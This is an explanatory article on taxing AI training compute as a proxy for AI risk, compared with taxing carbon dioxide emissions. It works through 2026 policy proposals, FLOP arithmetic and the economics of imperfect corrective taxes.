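# Taxing training compute as a proxy for AI risk, compared with taxing tonnes of carbon dioxide

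## Proposals to tax the computing power used to train AI

A compute tax is a tax on the computation that companies use to build or run artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and politicians debated the idea through much of 2026, and most of them were concerned with lost jobs and public revenue. A few writers instead want the tax to charge AI developers for the danger that powerful models create for everybody else, much as a carbon tax charges polluters for damage to the climate. Carbon suits this approach because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it. It is far from obvious that a unit of computation is similar enough for the approach to work for AI.

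"Danger" here means the expected harm to third parties from people misusing a trained model, for example to get help with a biological weapon, or losing control of one. It does not include job losses or electricity bills.

### Taxing smoke by taxing firewood

An externality is a cost, or sometimes a benefit, that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. For example, smoke from a household's wood stove may make the neighbours cough and wash their curtains more often, but the price of the wood doesn't include that harm. The usual remedy is a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces this idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used industrial smoke as an example in 1920. If the smoke from another kilogram of wood costs the neighbours 10 cents,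 the tax is 10 cents, and the household lights the stove only when the heat is worth the price of the wood plus the harm.

The town still has to choose a tax base, the quantity on which it charges the tax. Grams of smoke would be ideal, but measuring them would require an instrument in every chimney, whereas firewood is delivered by weight. A tax on firewood uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a harm nobody can measure directly. The proxy is imperfect because damp logs produce more smoke than dry ones but are taxed at the same rate.

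### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

The candidate proxy for AI risk is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training means adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. This work consists of additions and multiplications, each of which is one FLOP.

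FLOP, which counts the operations performed, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. A tax on FLOP falls on the work done, whereas a tax on FLOP per second would fall on the capacity of the hardware, even when the hardware sits idle.

For large language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP per parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the quantity of text that Faivre and Cen give for Meta's Llama 3, would therefore take about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.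 A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would need about 500 years for that, and ten thousand such chips would need about 18 days. At an illustrative rate of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, the developer would owe $6.3 million in either case.

Running the finished model, which is called inference, also uses computation, about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Our 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and its inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed 45 trillion tokens. A tax on inference grows with use, while a tax on training falls due before the model has any customers. Faivre and Cen think upstream taxes fit irreversible harms that arise in production, and they give as an example of an irreversible harm the unrestricted availability of frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) without guardrails. That is roughly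 the argument for focusing on training when the concern is dangerous models.

### Several taxes under one name

People who propose a "compute tax" may want to raise revenue, slow automation, cut data centres' energy use, or put a price on the risk of dangerous models. Each aim suggests a different tax base. Revenue is easiest to raise by taxing spending on AI services. Slowing automation calls for a tax on running models, since that is what replaces workers, and cutting energy use calls for a tax on kilowatt-hours. Only the aim of pricing risk gives a reason to single out training compute as a proxy for harm, and we consider only that aim from here on.

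The aims of raising revenue and slowing AI also conflict. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use destroys its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. They object that taxing training compute discourages the training that makes models better, but people who fear more capable models would want the tax to do this.

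Very little of the 2026 debate was about that fear. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, told *The Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax was a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation." Andrew Yang, who warned about automation in his 2020 presidential campaign, has also pushed for the tax. The economist Brian Albrecht names both men in an essay opposing it, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026). He argues that the tax would raise the cost of everything that depends on computing, that legislators could not define taxable compute (for example, whether to count a chip that renders a video game), and that the revenue would be small.

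The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the tax in the same month. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, ITIF predicts that the tax would slow productivity growth and doubts that it would protect either public revenue or jobs. ITIF estimates that labour's share of national income, about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. That estimate has no bearing on whether a model might help somebody build a weapon.

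One of ITIF's objections does carry over. It expects a compute tax to send data centres abroad, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places already competing for them. For a government that wants revenue this is a loss of business. For one that wants safety it may be worse, because a model can do harm far from the place of its training, and the tax would have bought nothing. (President Trump has threatened the reverse measure. On 20 November 2026, as Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*, reported, Trump promised a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, and gave no details.)

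### What legislators have tabled

As of early December 2026, no American legislature appears to have enacted a tax charged per FLOP or introduced a bill for one. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists levies on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, including a token tax and a tariff on AI chips, but no tax on training compute by that name. Discussion outside the United States is vaguer. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that Europe should tax AI but admitted not knowing how, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

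There are many other bills. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* surveyed the federal ones in August, and Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) covers the one state measure in the table.

| Measure | Tax base | Intended benefit | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | Half the equity of large AI companies | Payments and services for the public | In Senate committee since 18 June |
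| Virginia budget bill HB 30 | Electricity that data centres use | A "fair share" from the industry | Through the legislature on 22 June |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | Value of tokens sold or AI revenue, whichever is higher | Public jobs programmes | In House committees since 6 August |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Salinas) | Data-centre electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands, clean-up, infrastructure | Before the House since August |
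| Wyden data-centre proposal | Gross receipts of data-centre operators | Displaced workers and affected communities | White paper in August |

Casar's tax rate would rise with unemployment (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026), so the tax is almost certainly meant to address job losses. Wyden was still promoting the data-centre tax in late October (Bramwell, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, 2026).

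The Sanders bill comes closest to a tax on training, but it uses compute only as a threshold, as several AI safety laws do. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with more than $200 million in AI receipts can fall within the tax by developing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 operations (FLOP), slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter model above would need. Running data centres or supplying computing infrastructure also brings a company in. A covered company would hand over half its equity whether its largest model took 10^25 FLOP or a hundred times that. The Treasury would have to adjust the threshold every year for improvements in training efficiency, which allows for the same number of operations producing a more capable model over time.

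### The production-efficiency objection

Albrecht's main argument comes from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. The theorem implies that a government that needs revenue should tax what people consume, not the goods that firms use to make other goods. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, is the most careful application of the theorem to AI.

Suppose, for example, that a drug company can screen a batch of molecules with $100 of computing or $110 of laboratory work. It chooses computing. If the government then puts a $20 tax on the computing, the company switches to the laboratory, uses $10 more in real resources for the same result, and pays no tax. A tax on the finished medicine would have raised money without changing the company's choice of method.

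Korinek and Lockwood treat a compute tax as a tax on capital that discourages investment in AI infrastructure. They would keep it mainly for a distant stage when AI systems own much of the economy and use its output for purposes other than human consumption. Until then, they prefer taxing AI services when consumers buy them.

This does not settle the case for a corrective tax, because the theorem assumes that the prices firms face already include the harm they do. Suppose the $100 of computing also does $20 of harm to strangers. Its full cost is then $120, compared with $110 for the laboratory's alternative, so the tax that wasted $10 in the first case saves $10 in this one. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge this limit. They say in a footnote that they study taxation as a way to raise revenue and leave aside its use against externalities from AI development, including existential risk (the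 risk of human extinction or something comparable). Their list of lessons for today's economy recommends taxing negative externalities. But their summary of compute taxes recommends an exemption for AI development, which a tax on dangerous models would have to cover.

In the example, the tax helps because the computing does $20 of harm. The objection still applies to computing that harms nobody, where the same tax wastes $10 again. A compute tax aimed at risk is therefore exempt from Diamond and Mirrlees's result only to the extent that FLOP correspond to harm, and Albrecht is right about the tax where they don't.

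Albrecht briefly considers the case for a corrective tax. The Economic Forces essay states Pigou's rule, then adds that the right tax might be negative, meaning a subsidy, if experience with AI chips lowers costs for everyone or cheap compute leads to inventions elsewhere. Albrecht doubts that anyone could design the subsidy well and generally distrusts externality arguments, since people can assert whatever spillover suits them. That is a fair complaint about the size of the tax. Faivre and Cen themselves call the probability and expected harm of catastrophic risks "inherently speculative", so even an ideal tax base would leave the rate a matter of judgement.

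### What a corrective tax needs from its base

Faivre and Cen say a corrective tax should be levied on the harmful activity itself or its closest measurable proxy. Authorities must be able to verify the taxed quantity from records or reports. The payer must also be able to reduce it, because otherwise the tax raises revenue without changing behaviour.

Training compute can be measured reasonably well. A developer knows how many parameters and tokens went into a model and can estimate the compute from them, and an auditor could compare that estimate with the hours of chip time the developer bought or logged. A developer can also reduce training compute, at least by training a smaller model or using less data.

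It is much harder to show that training compute closely tracks harm. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk as an externality because companies keep the gains from frontier development and do not pay for the danger, but they do not propose a corrective tax on training compute. They mention compute as a possible base for a levy to fund regulators, where it only has to indicate which companies create work for them. For the risks of large models, they instead suggest taxes on excess profits, and concede that these would not price any particular harm at the margin. They also warn that a uniform tax on a proxy works badly when the same input does different amounts of damage in different places, as using a gallon of water does in a dry region and a wet one. With FLOP the difference could be far larger, since the same amount of arithmetic might go into a weather model or into one that helps design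 viruses. Some proposals for pricing AI risk try to account for this with permits weighted by risk or taxes that rise more steeply than compute.

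## Why one tonne of carbon dioxide can be taxed like any other

A tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) does the same damage wherever it comes from. A tonne from a power station in Poland adds as much to global warming as a tonne from motorbikes in Jakarta, so a tax collector only needs to know how many tonnes were emitted.

### A gas that spreads and stays

Winds mix CO2 through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, while its effect on the climate lasts indefinitely, according to Tarasova, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The state of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere*. Most of the warming from a tonne therefore happens after the gas has spread around the globe, when its source no longer matters.

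The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, estimates that land and oceans have absorbed a nearly constant 56 percent of each year's CO2 emissions over the past six decades. Plants and seawater absorb CO2 from the same mixed air, whoever emitted it, so this absorption reduces the effect of everybody's tonnes equally.

The warming caused by CO2 also rises almost linearly with the total amount people have emitted, according to the IPCC's 2021 assessment. Every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People emitted roughly 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which comes to about 1.1°C of warming at the central estimate.

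Harm need not increase in proportion to warming, and a fourth degree would probably do more harm than the first. Economists call the harm from one more unit of a pollutant its marginal damage. The marginal damage of CO2 may well rise as the planet warms, but it would rise for every emitter at the same time.

### Sulphur dioxide, where the place matters

Sulphur dioxide also comes from burning coal, but it stays in the air for only days and does most of its damage to people downwind. In *Efficient Pollution Regulations* (2007), the economists Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn calculated how much the location matters in the United States. They used a model that follows pollution from its source through the weather to people's lungs, and puts a dollar value on the resulting deaths and other losses. They calculated the national damage from a year's actual emissions, added one ton of one pollutant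 at one source, and ran the model again. The difference between the two totals is the marginal damage of that ton in that place. With six pollutants and nearly 10,000 sources, this took about 60,000 runs.

A summary for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, put the damage from a ton of sulphur dioxide at $970 for the median source. But a ton from Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City, did 50 times as much damage as a ton from Klamath County in rural Oregon. For fine particles, the ratio between the most and least harmful places was about 170 to 1. Pollution released at ground level also did more harm than pollution from a tall stack, especially in cities.

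The American permit market for sulphur dioxide let power plants trade ton for ton despite these differences. A plant in Hudson County, New Jersey, could buy a permit from one in Klamath County, Oregon, and emit the ton itself, which left total emissions unchanged but multiplied the damage from that ton by 50. Muller and Mendelsohn proposed exchange rates based on damage, so that the New Jersey plant would need 50 Oregon permits for each ton. The published version of their study, *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (2009), estimated that such rates would save between $310 million and $940 million a year. For CO2, the correct exchange rate is one to one everywhere, and no model is needed to find it.

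This equality applies only to the harm from the CO2 itself. A litre of petrol burned in a city traffic jam does more harm than a litre burned on an empty road, because it also adds to congestion and dirty air. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, treat congestion and dirty air as separate harms and would keep existing petrol taxes alongside a carbon tax.

### Weighing the fuel instead of the smoke

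An emissions tax falls on the pollutant itself, while an input tax falls on something that producers use, such as fuel, whose quantity is linked to the harm. Most carbon taxes are input taxes, despite their name. The Nordic countries, which were among the first to adopt them, based theirs on the carbon content of fuels, as Smulders and Vollebergh (2001), in *Green Taxes and Administrative Costs*, describe. (When Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, likens metering compute to measuring carbon at the smokestack, the comparison is with something that most carbon taxes avoid doing.)

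The substitution works because burning a fuel doesn't destroy its carbon. Practically every carbon atom leaves the fire attached to two oxygen atoms from the air. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units and the two oxygen atoms add 32, so 12 tonnes of carbon become 44 tonnes of CO2:

CO2 released = mass of fuel × carbon share × 44/12

Natural gas is mostly methane, which has one carbon atom and four hydrogen atoms per molecule. Carbon makes up 12 of the molecule's 16 units of mass, or 75 percent. Burning a tonne of methane therefore releases 0.75 × 44/12, or 2.75 tonnes of CO2. At an illustrative $100 per tonne of CO2, the tax on a tonne of methane is $275, and the supplier can pay it before anyone burns the gas.

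The same $100 per tonne produces a different tax rate for each fuel. Metcalf and Weisbach give emissions of 54 kilograms of CO2 per million British thermal units (a measure of heat) for natural gas, 74 for crude oil and 93 to 104 for coal, depending on the grade. The tax on that much heat would be $5.40 for gas, $7.40 for oil and $9.30 to $10.40 for coal. A power company choosing between coal and gas would face the same difference in cost as if it were taxed on CO2 measured at its chimneys.

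Taxing fuel is also far cheaper than measuring exhaust. When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, the United States had 247 million registered motor vehicles but only 146 operating refineries. They calculated that a tax collected at fewer than 3,000 points, mostly mines, refineries and gas operators, could cover 80 percent of the country's greenhouse gas emissions.

Governments can set bad rates on a good tax base. Smulders and Vollebergh found that in the late 1990s Norway taxed coal at a much lower rate than natural gas, although coal contains more carbon per unit of energy. Denmark, Norway and Sweden also gave some industries large discounts. The governments knew how much carbon the fuels contained and chose to tax some of it less, so the proxy was not at fault.

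### Carbon that never reaches the air

Smulders and Vollebergh warn that taxing the carbon in fuel is not quite the same as taxing emissions, because a company may be able to remove the carbon before it escapes. This is a form of abatement, meaning anything a producer does to reduce harm. Suppose a power station burns a tonne of methane, captures 90 percent of the CO2 and stores it underground. It emits 0.275 tonnes of CO2 instead of 2.75, but still pays $275 in tax because it used just as much fuel. The tax alone gives the station no reason to install capture equipment.

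Metcalf and Weisbach would solve this with a credit for each tonne stored. In the example, the credit is worth $247.50, which leaves a net tax of $27.50, the same as under an emissions tax. They would let companies sell their credits, because the company that stores the carbon is often not the one that paid the tax at the mine or gas plant.

Oil and gas made into products need a similar correction. Metcalf and Weisbach would refund the tax on asphalt in full because it keeps all its carbon. For chemical feedstocks, such as the raw material for plastics, they suggest a credit for 62 percent of the carbon, the share that the US government's emissions inventory assumed stays in the product. This credit is less exact than the one for captured carbon, because a manufacturer whose products retain 80 percent of the carbon would receive the same credit as one whose products retain 40 percent.

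A carbon tax can cover other greenhouse gases by using a warming index, which is the number of tonnes of CO2 that would cause as much warming as one tonne of the gas over a chosen period, usually 100 years. Metcalf and Weisbach used an index of 23,900 for sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas in electrical equipment, so a tax of $25 per tonne of CO2 becomes $597,500 per tonne of that gas. They used 21 for methane, but the current value for methane from fossil fuels is about 30.

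The choice of 100 years as the period for comparing the warming from different gases is somewhat arbitrary, and it matters most for short-lived gases. Methane lasts about nine years in the air, so its warming relative to CO2 would be much higher if measured over 20 years. The rate for converting methane to CO2 is therefore partly a convention, but every tonne of methane released in the same year still counts equally, wherever it comes from.

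Some gases leak slowly from equipment, where nobody can meter them. For the coolant in car air conditioners, Metcalf and Weisbach propose a deposit. The buyer of a new car might pay $1,000, the tax due if all the coolant escaped. Whoever scraps the car would get a refund for the coolant still inside, so only the coolant that leaked would be taxed.

### Methane leaks

Natural gas that leaks from wells and pipes is harder to tax because the amount leaked doesn't follow from the amount sold. Metcalf and Weisbach report that American methane emissions from processing, moving and storing natural gas fell by about 20 percent between 1990 and 2006, while gas consumption grew. Leakage depends on valves, seals and inspections, which differ between companies and improve over time, whereas the chemistry of burning gas stays the same.

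If two pipeline companies each deliver a million tonnes of methane a year, burning each company's gas releases 2.75 million tonnes of CO2. Suppose one company also loses 10,000 tonnes through leaks and the other loses 30,000. With a warming index of 30, the leaks are equivalent to 300,000 and 900,000 tonnes of CO2. Both companies would owe the same tax on delivered gas, so the leakier one would save no tax by repairing its pipes.

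Metcalf and Weisbach suggest measuring the gas that enters and leaves each part of the network and taxing whatever is missing. This replaces the proxy with a direct estimate of emissions. They doubt this would work at the wells, where they would rather require particular equipment or procedures.

### A disputed price that every tonne shares

The size of the tax is much less certain than the chemistry, because estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from one additional tonne of CO2, vary enormously. *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* (Tol, 2026) collects 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. Their average is $411 per tonne of carbon, or about $112 per tonne of CO2 (dividing by 44/12). A few very high estimates pull up this average, and the most common values are between $14 and $20 per tonne of CO2. Papers new to this edition of the database average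 about $172.

The estimated cost of a tonne also depends on which damages researchers include. In January 2026 a team at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography added harm to the oceans to an earlier estimate, which raised it by 91 percent to $97.20 per tonne (Good Morning America, *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change*, 2026). Critics distrust such estimates altogether. In *Social Cost of Carbon*, Gae and Dayaratna (2025) tested a model that the US Environmental Protection Agency had adopted and found its results highly sensitive to the time horizon and to how strongly the climate responds to CO2.

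These disputes are all about the cost of a tonne, and whatever the true figure is, it applies to every tonne emitted at the same time. If a government sets the tax at $112 per tonne and the true cost turns out to be $172, every emitter has paid $60 too little per tonne and emissions have been too high. But the tax has still led emitters to make the cuts that cost less than $112 per tonne, wherever they were available, and the government can correct the error for everyone by changing the tax rate. Metcalf and Weisbach recommend starting with a crude estimate and having an expert agency revise it as evidence arrives.

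Sulphur dioxide shows that variation in damage between units is a different problem from uncertainty about damage. Muller and Mendelsohn's model gives a damage figure for every source. Even if those figures were exact, a single tax at the median of $970 per ton would be too high in Klamath County, Oregon, and far too low in Hudson County, New Jersey. Raising the tax would reduce the error in Hudson County but increase it in Klamath County. More research into the average would not help. In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018) trace the cost of imperfect taxes to this kind of variation.

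The social cost of carbon changes with the year of emission. In Tol's data it rises by about 2 percent a year, so a cost of $112 today would be about $137 in ten years. A legislature can write that increase into the law in advance, and it would apply equally to all emitters.

### Four conditions for a good proxy

Smulders and Vollebergh conclude that an input tax is an attractive substitute for an emissions tax if the input is closely linked to the emission, producers have few other ways to reduce the emission, and measuring the emission is expensive. The expense is a reason to look for a proxy in the first place. Their other two requirements help to identify a good one, but because they were studying CO2 they could take equal damage for granted. With the lessons of sulphur dioxide and leaking gas added, and with credits allowed for captured carbon, there are four conditions:

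1. Each unit of the input produces a fixed amount of the emission. A tonne of methane yields 2.75 tonnes of CO2 in any boiler that burns it completely.
2. Each unit of the emission does the same damage, whoever releases it. CO2 meets this condition, and sulphur dioxide misses it by a factor of up to 50.
3. The ratio of emission to input is stable over time. The factor of 44/12 is permanent, whereas the methane that leaks per tonne of gas sold fell substantially in 16 years.
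4. Abatement either reduces the taxed quantity or can earn a credit. A power station that burns less gas pays less tax automatically, but one that stores its CO2 underground needs the credit.

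## What is lost when an input is taxed instead of the harm

Training compute can be worth taxing even if it doesn't meet all four of the conditions that carbon meets, because a tax on a mediocre proxy can still do some good. Economists have ways to calculate how much of the ideal tax's benefit such a tax delivers. Part of the ideal tax's benefit is lost because taxpayers can't lower their tax by making the input less harmful. More is lost because a single rate is too high for some taxpayers and too low for others.

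### The filter nobody buys

Suppose a household burns 1,000 kilograms of wood each winter, and the smoke does its neighbours 10 cents of harm per kilogram, or $100 in total. A chimney filter costing $30 a winter would remove 80 percent of the smoke. Under a tax on smoke, the household owes $100 without the filter and $20 with it, so it buys the filter and saves $50 after paying for it. Under a tax of 10 cents per kilogram of wood, it owes $100 either way and has no reason to buy the filter. The neighbours then suffer $80 of harm that the $30 filter would have prevented.

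In general, a producer's emissions e depend on the amount of input x and the amount of abatement a:

e = f(x, a)

Emissions e = f(x, a) rise with the input x and fall with abatement a. They cause damage D(e), with marginal damage D′(e). The derivative ∂f/∂x is the increase in emissions from one more unit of input when abatement is held fixed.

Under an emissions tax equal to D′, another unit of input adds D′ × ∂f/∂x to the producer's tax bill, which equals the harm it does. Another unit of abatement reduces the bill by the harm it prevents. The producer's incentives to use less input and to abate more therefore both match the harm avoided. An input tax equal to D′ × ∂f/∂x gives the same incentive to use less input but no incentive to abate, because abatement, a, does not affect the bill.

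Even the incentive to use less input is right only where ∂f/∂x is the same for everyone. A kilogram of wood does 10 cents of harm under a bare chimney and 2 cents under a filtered one, so no single tax on wood suits both. (Where location matters, as with sulphur dioxide, D′ differs between payers as well.)

For a compute tax, x is the number of FLOP used in training, and a is whatever a developer does to make a trained model less dangerous, such as guarding its parameters against theft or blocking requests for help with weapons. Neither of these precautions lowers the developer's tax. Some precautions raise it, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because that training also uses FLOP.

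Taxing an input instead of the harm loses more when the abatement it fails to encourage would have been cheap. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*, compared a tax on emissions with a tax on a polluting industry's output, which has the same flaw as an input tax. In their model of a whole economy, firms can produce less or pollute less per unit, but an output tax only encourages them to produce less. With plausible parameters, introducing a small emissions tax did more than twice as much good as introducing a small output tax. The gap widened when firms could more easily replace emissions with other inputs.

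Fullerton and colleagues found that a tax on output, though blunter than a tax on emissions, should raise the product's price by just as much. If the unavailable emissions tax would have raised the price by 12 percent, the output tax should also raise it by 12 percent.

A Swedish charge restored some of the incentive that is lost when an input is taxed instead of the harm. In the early 1990s Sweden charged large heat and power producers about 40 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides. Producers without measuring equipment paid on an assumed emission rate that was higher than the typical actual rate, so a reasonably clean plant could save money by installing a meter.

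### Diamond's weighted average

If a government can set only one rate, the obvious choice is the average harm per unit. Two years after publishing the production-efficiency theorem with Mirrlees, Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that the plain average is generally wrong. Each use should count in proportion to how strongly it responds to the price:

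best uniform rate = Σ(s × h) / Σs

Here h is the harm per unit of input in a given use, s is how many fewer units go to that use when the tax rises by a dollar, and Σ means the sum over all uses.

The weights make sense because a tax does good only by changing what people do. If owners of clean cars drive the same distance at any petrol price, while owners of dirty cars drive less when the price rises, the government can set the petrol tax at the full harm from a dirty car. Owners of clean cars then pay more than the harm they cause, but they drive just as much as before, so the tax doesn't prevent any worthwhile trips.

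This pattern is milder among real cars. In *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2013) studied California's compulsory emissions inspections, which record each car's exhaust and odometer reading. They compared the distance driven between inspections with the price of petrol at the time. When the fuel cost of a mile rose by 10 percent, the quarter of cars emitting the most nitrogen oxides covered about 2.9 percent fewer miles, while the mileage of the cleanest quarter hardly changed. In 1998 the average harm from local air pollution was 61 cents per gallon of petrol, but Diamond's weighted average was 86 cents.

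If the developers of the most dangerous models are also the richest, a tax on compute may barely affect their plans. The best rate would then be lower than the average harm per FLOP.

Diamond's rule requires that each person's demand depend only on the price, but on a busy road it also depends on how many other people are driving. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of teaching notes on Diamond's model, gives a two-driver example in which the best toll is zero even though both drivers do harm. A small toll makes the first driver drive less, and the second drives more because the road is emptier. The first driver cuts back by about 3.3 times as much as the second adds, but each unit of the second driver's travel does about 3.3 times as much harm, so the two effects cancel. Something similar could happen in AI if a tax slowed a careful developer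 and a more reckless competitor expanded to take its customers.

### Three uses and one rate

An invented example lets us calculate how much a single rate loses when harms differ. Suppose three uses of an input do $1, $2 and $9 of harm per unit. Each use consumes 20 units without a tax and one unit less for every dollar of tax per unit. The demand slopes are therefore equal, and none of the taxes considered here drives a use to zero. Harm per unit is constant, and there is no abatement.

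A tax of t dollars cuts a use by t units. If each unit does h dollars of harm, the cut prevents t × h of harm. It also costs the users something. The first unit they give up was worth barely more than its price, and the last was worth t dollars more, so they lose t/2 per unit on average, or t²/2 altogether. The tax they pay on the remaining units is no loss to society, because the government receives it. The net gain is:

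gain = t × h − t²/2

This reaches its maximum, h²/2, when t equals h. With equal slopes, Diamond's weighted average is the plain average, $4.

| Harm per unit | Gain if each use pays for its own harm | Gain if every use pays $4 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.50 | −$4.00 |
| $2 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| $9 | $40.50 | $28.00 |
| Total | $43.00 | $24.00 |

The uniform tax achieves 24/43, or 56 percent, of the ideal gain. It causes a net loss on the least harmful use, reducing it by four units when it should fall by one. Nearly all the ideal gain comes from the most harmful use, which is taxed less than half as much as it should be.

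The same calculation works for any number of uses. The average ideal gain per use is half the mean of h², and the average gain from the best uniform tax is half the square of the mean of h. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the ratio of the two gains simplifies to:

share of ideal gain = 1 / (1 + CV²)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of harm per unit divided by its mean. In the example the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 3.56, so CV² is 0.79 and the share is 1/(1 + 0.79), or 56 percent, as before.

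Multiplying all three harms by ten would leave CV and the share unchanged. A government could therefore be very unsure how dangerous AI is overall and still know roughly how good a proxy compute is, if it knew how widely harm per FLOP varied relative to its average. It would still have to choose the rate. In the example, a tax of $8, twice the best uniform rate, produces no gain, and any higher tax is worse than none.

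### When a few uses do most of the harm

Harms often have a long tail, with many small values and a few very large ones. A common model for this pattern is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the harm's natural logarithm, CV² equals exp(σ²) − 1, and the share of the ideal gain is exp(−σ²). Knittel and Sandler proved this result for drivers who respond equally to a petrol tax but whose cars differ in harm per mile.

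In the table below, a typical spread of a factor of 2 means that about two thirds of units do between half and twice the median harm.

| Typical spread of harm per unit | Share of the ideal gain from the best uniform tax |
|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 85% |
| Factor of 2 | 62% |
| Factor of 3 | 30% |
| Factor of 5 | 7.5% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.5% |

The share falls so fast because a few extreme cases pull up the average. When harm per unit has a typical spread of a factor of 10, the mean is about 14 times the median. A tax equal to the mean is too high for about seven units in eight and far too low for the rare units that do most of the harm.

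Californian cars had a typical spread of about a factor of 3.4, for which the formula gives 23 percent. Knittel and Sandler also simulated the tax with the harms and price responses of the actual cars, and found that the best uniform petrol tax removed 30 percent of the loss caused by local air pollution, slightly more than the formula predicts. Using the plain average instead of Diamond's weighted average reduced the figure only to 27 percent, so most of the remaining loss came from taxing every car at the same rate. *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018), a later version of the study, also puts the benefit at less than a third.

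For CO2, by contrast, the same petrol tax is almost perfect.

In an earlier study, *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, Fullerton and West (2010) estimated that a petrol tax does much better, achieving 62 percent of the gain from an ideal emissions tax, or 71 percent when combined with taxes on engine size and vehicle age. They matched the cars of 1,261 people in a spending survey to similar cars that the state had tested, but had no information on how well the owners maintained their pollution controls. Knittel and Sandler had readings from the cars themselves, and found wide differences even among cars of the same model and year. The difference in data probably explains part of the gap between the two estimates, because assigning the same emissions to every car of a type removes some of the variation that makes petrol a poor proxy for emissions. Estimating AI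 risk by broad class of model would have the same problem.

### Measuring a proxy with a regression

Some proxies vary from product to product, and the tax varies with them. American fuel-economy rules, for example, in effect tax cars more if they use more petrol per mile. Jacobsen and colleagues worked out how to judge such a tax with a regression, which fits a straight line through a set of points. Each point is a product, with the taxed quantity on the horizontal axis and the true harm on the vertical axis. The R² of the regression is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for.

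The method works because the loss from taxing a product at the wrong rate grows with the square of the error. In the three-use example the errors at a tax of $4 are 3, 2 and −5 dollars. Half the sum of their squares is 19, exactly the gap between 43 and 24. Fitting a regression line minimises the sum of squared errors, so under certain assumptions the line also gives the best available tax for each product:

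1. The harm from each unit of a product stays the same whatever the taxes are.
2. Demand responds linearly to the taxes over the relevant range.
3. Errors in the tax rates are unrelated to how strongly demand for each product responds to its own price, and products with similar errors are not especially close substitutes for one another.

R² then measures the share of the possible gain that the proxy tax achieves. Jacobsen and colleagues measure that gain relative to a uniform tax on every product equal to the average harm, rather than relative to no tax. A proxy unrelated to harm therefore gets an R² of zero, even though the uniform tax may already have done a lot of good.

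The two measures are easy to combine when the products have equal demand slopes. In the three-use example, a uniform tax captures 56 percent of the ideal gain. A tax on a proxy with an R² of 0.5 would recover half of the remaining 44 percent, for a total of 78 percent.

They apply this to American fuel-economy rules, which still relied on a 1978 laboratory test although the government had introduced a more realistic one in 2008. On average, the old test understated the cost of fuel over a car's life by $1,700. But a regression of the new ratings on the old ones gave an R² above 0.97, so rules based on the old test could still achieve over 95 percent of the gain. Most of the old test's error was predictable, and a regulator can correct predictable error by adjusting the tax schedule.

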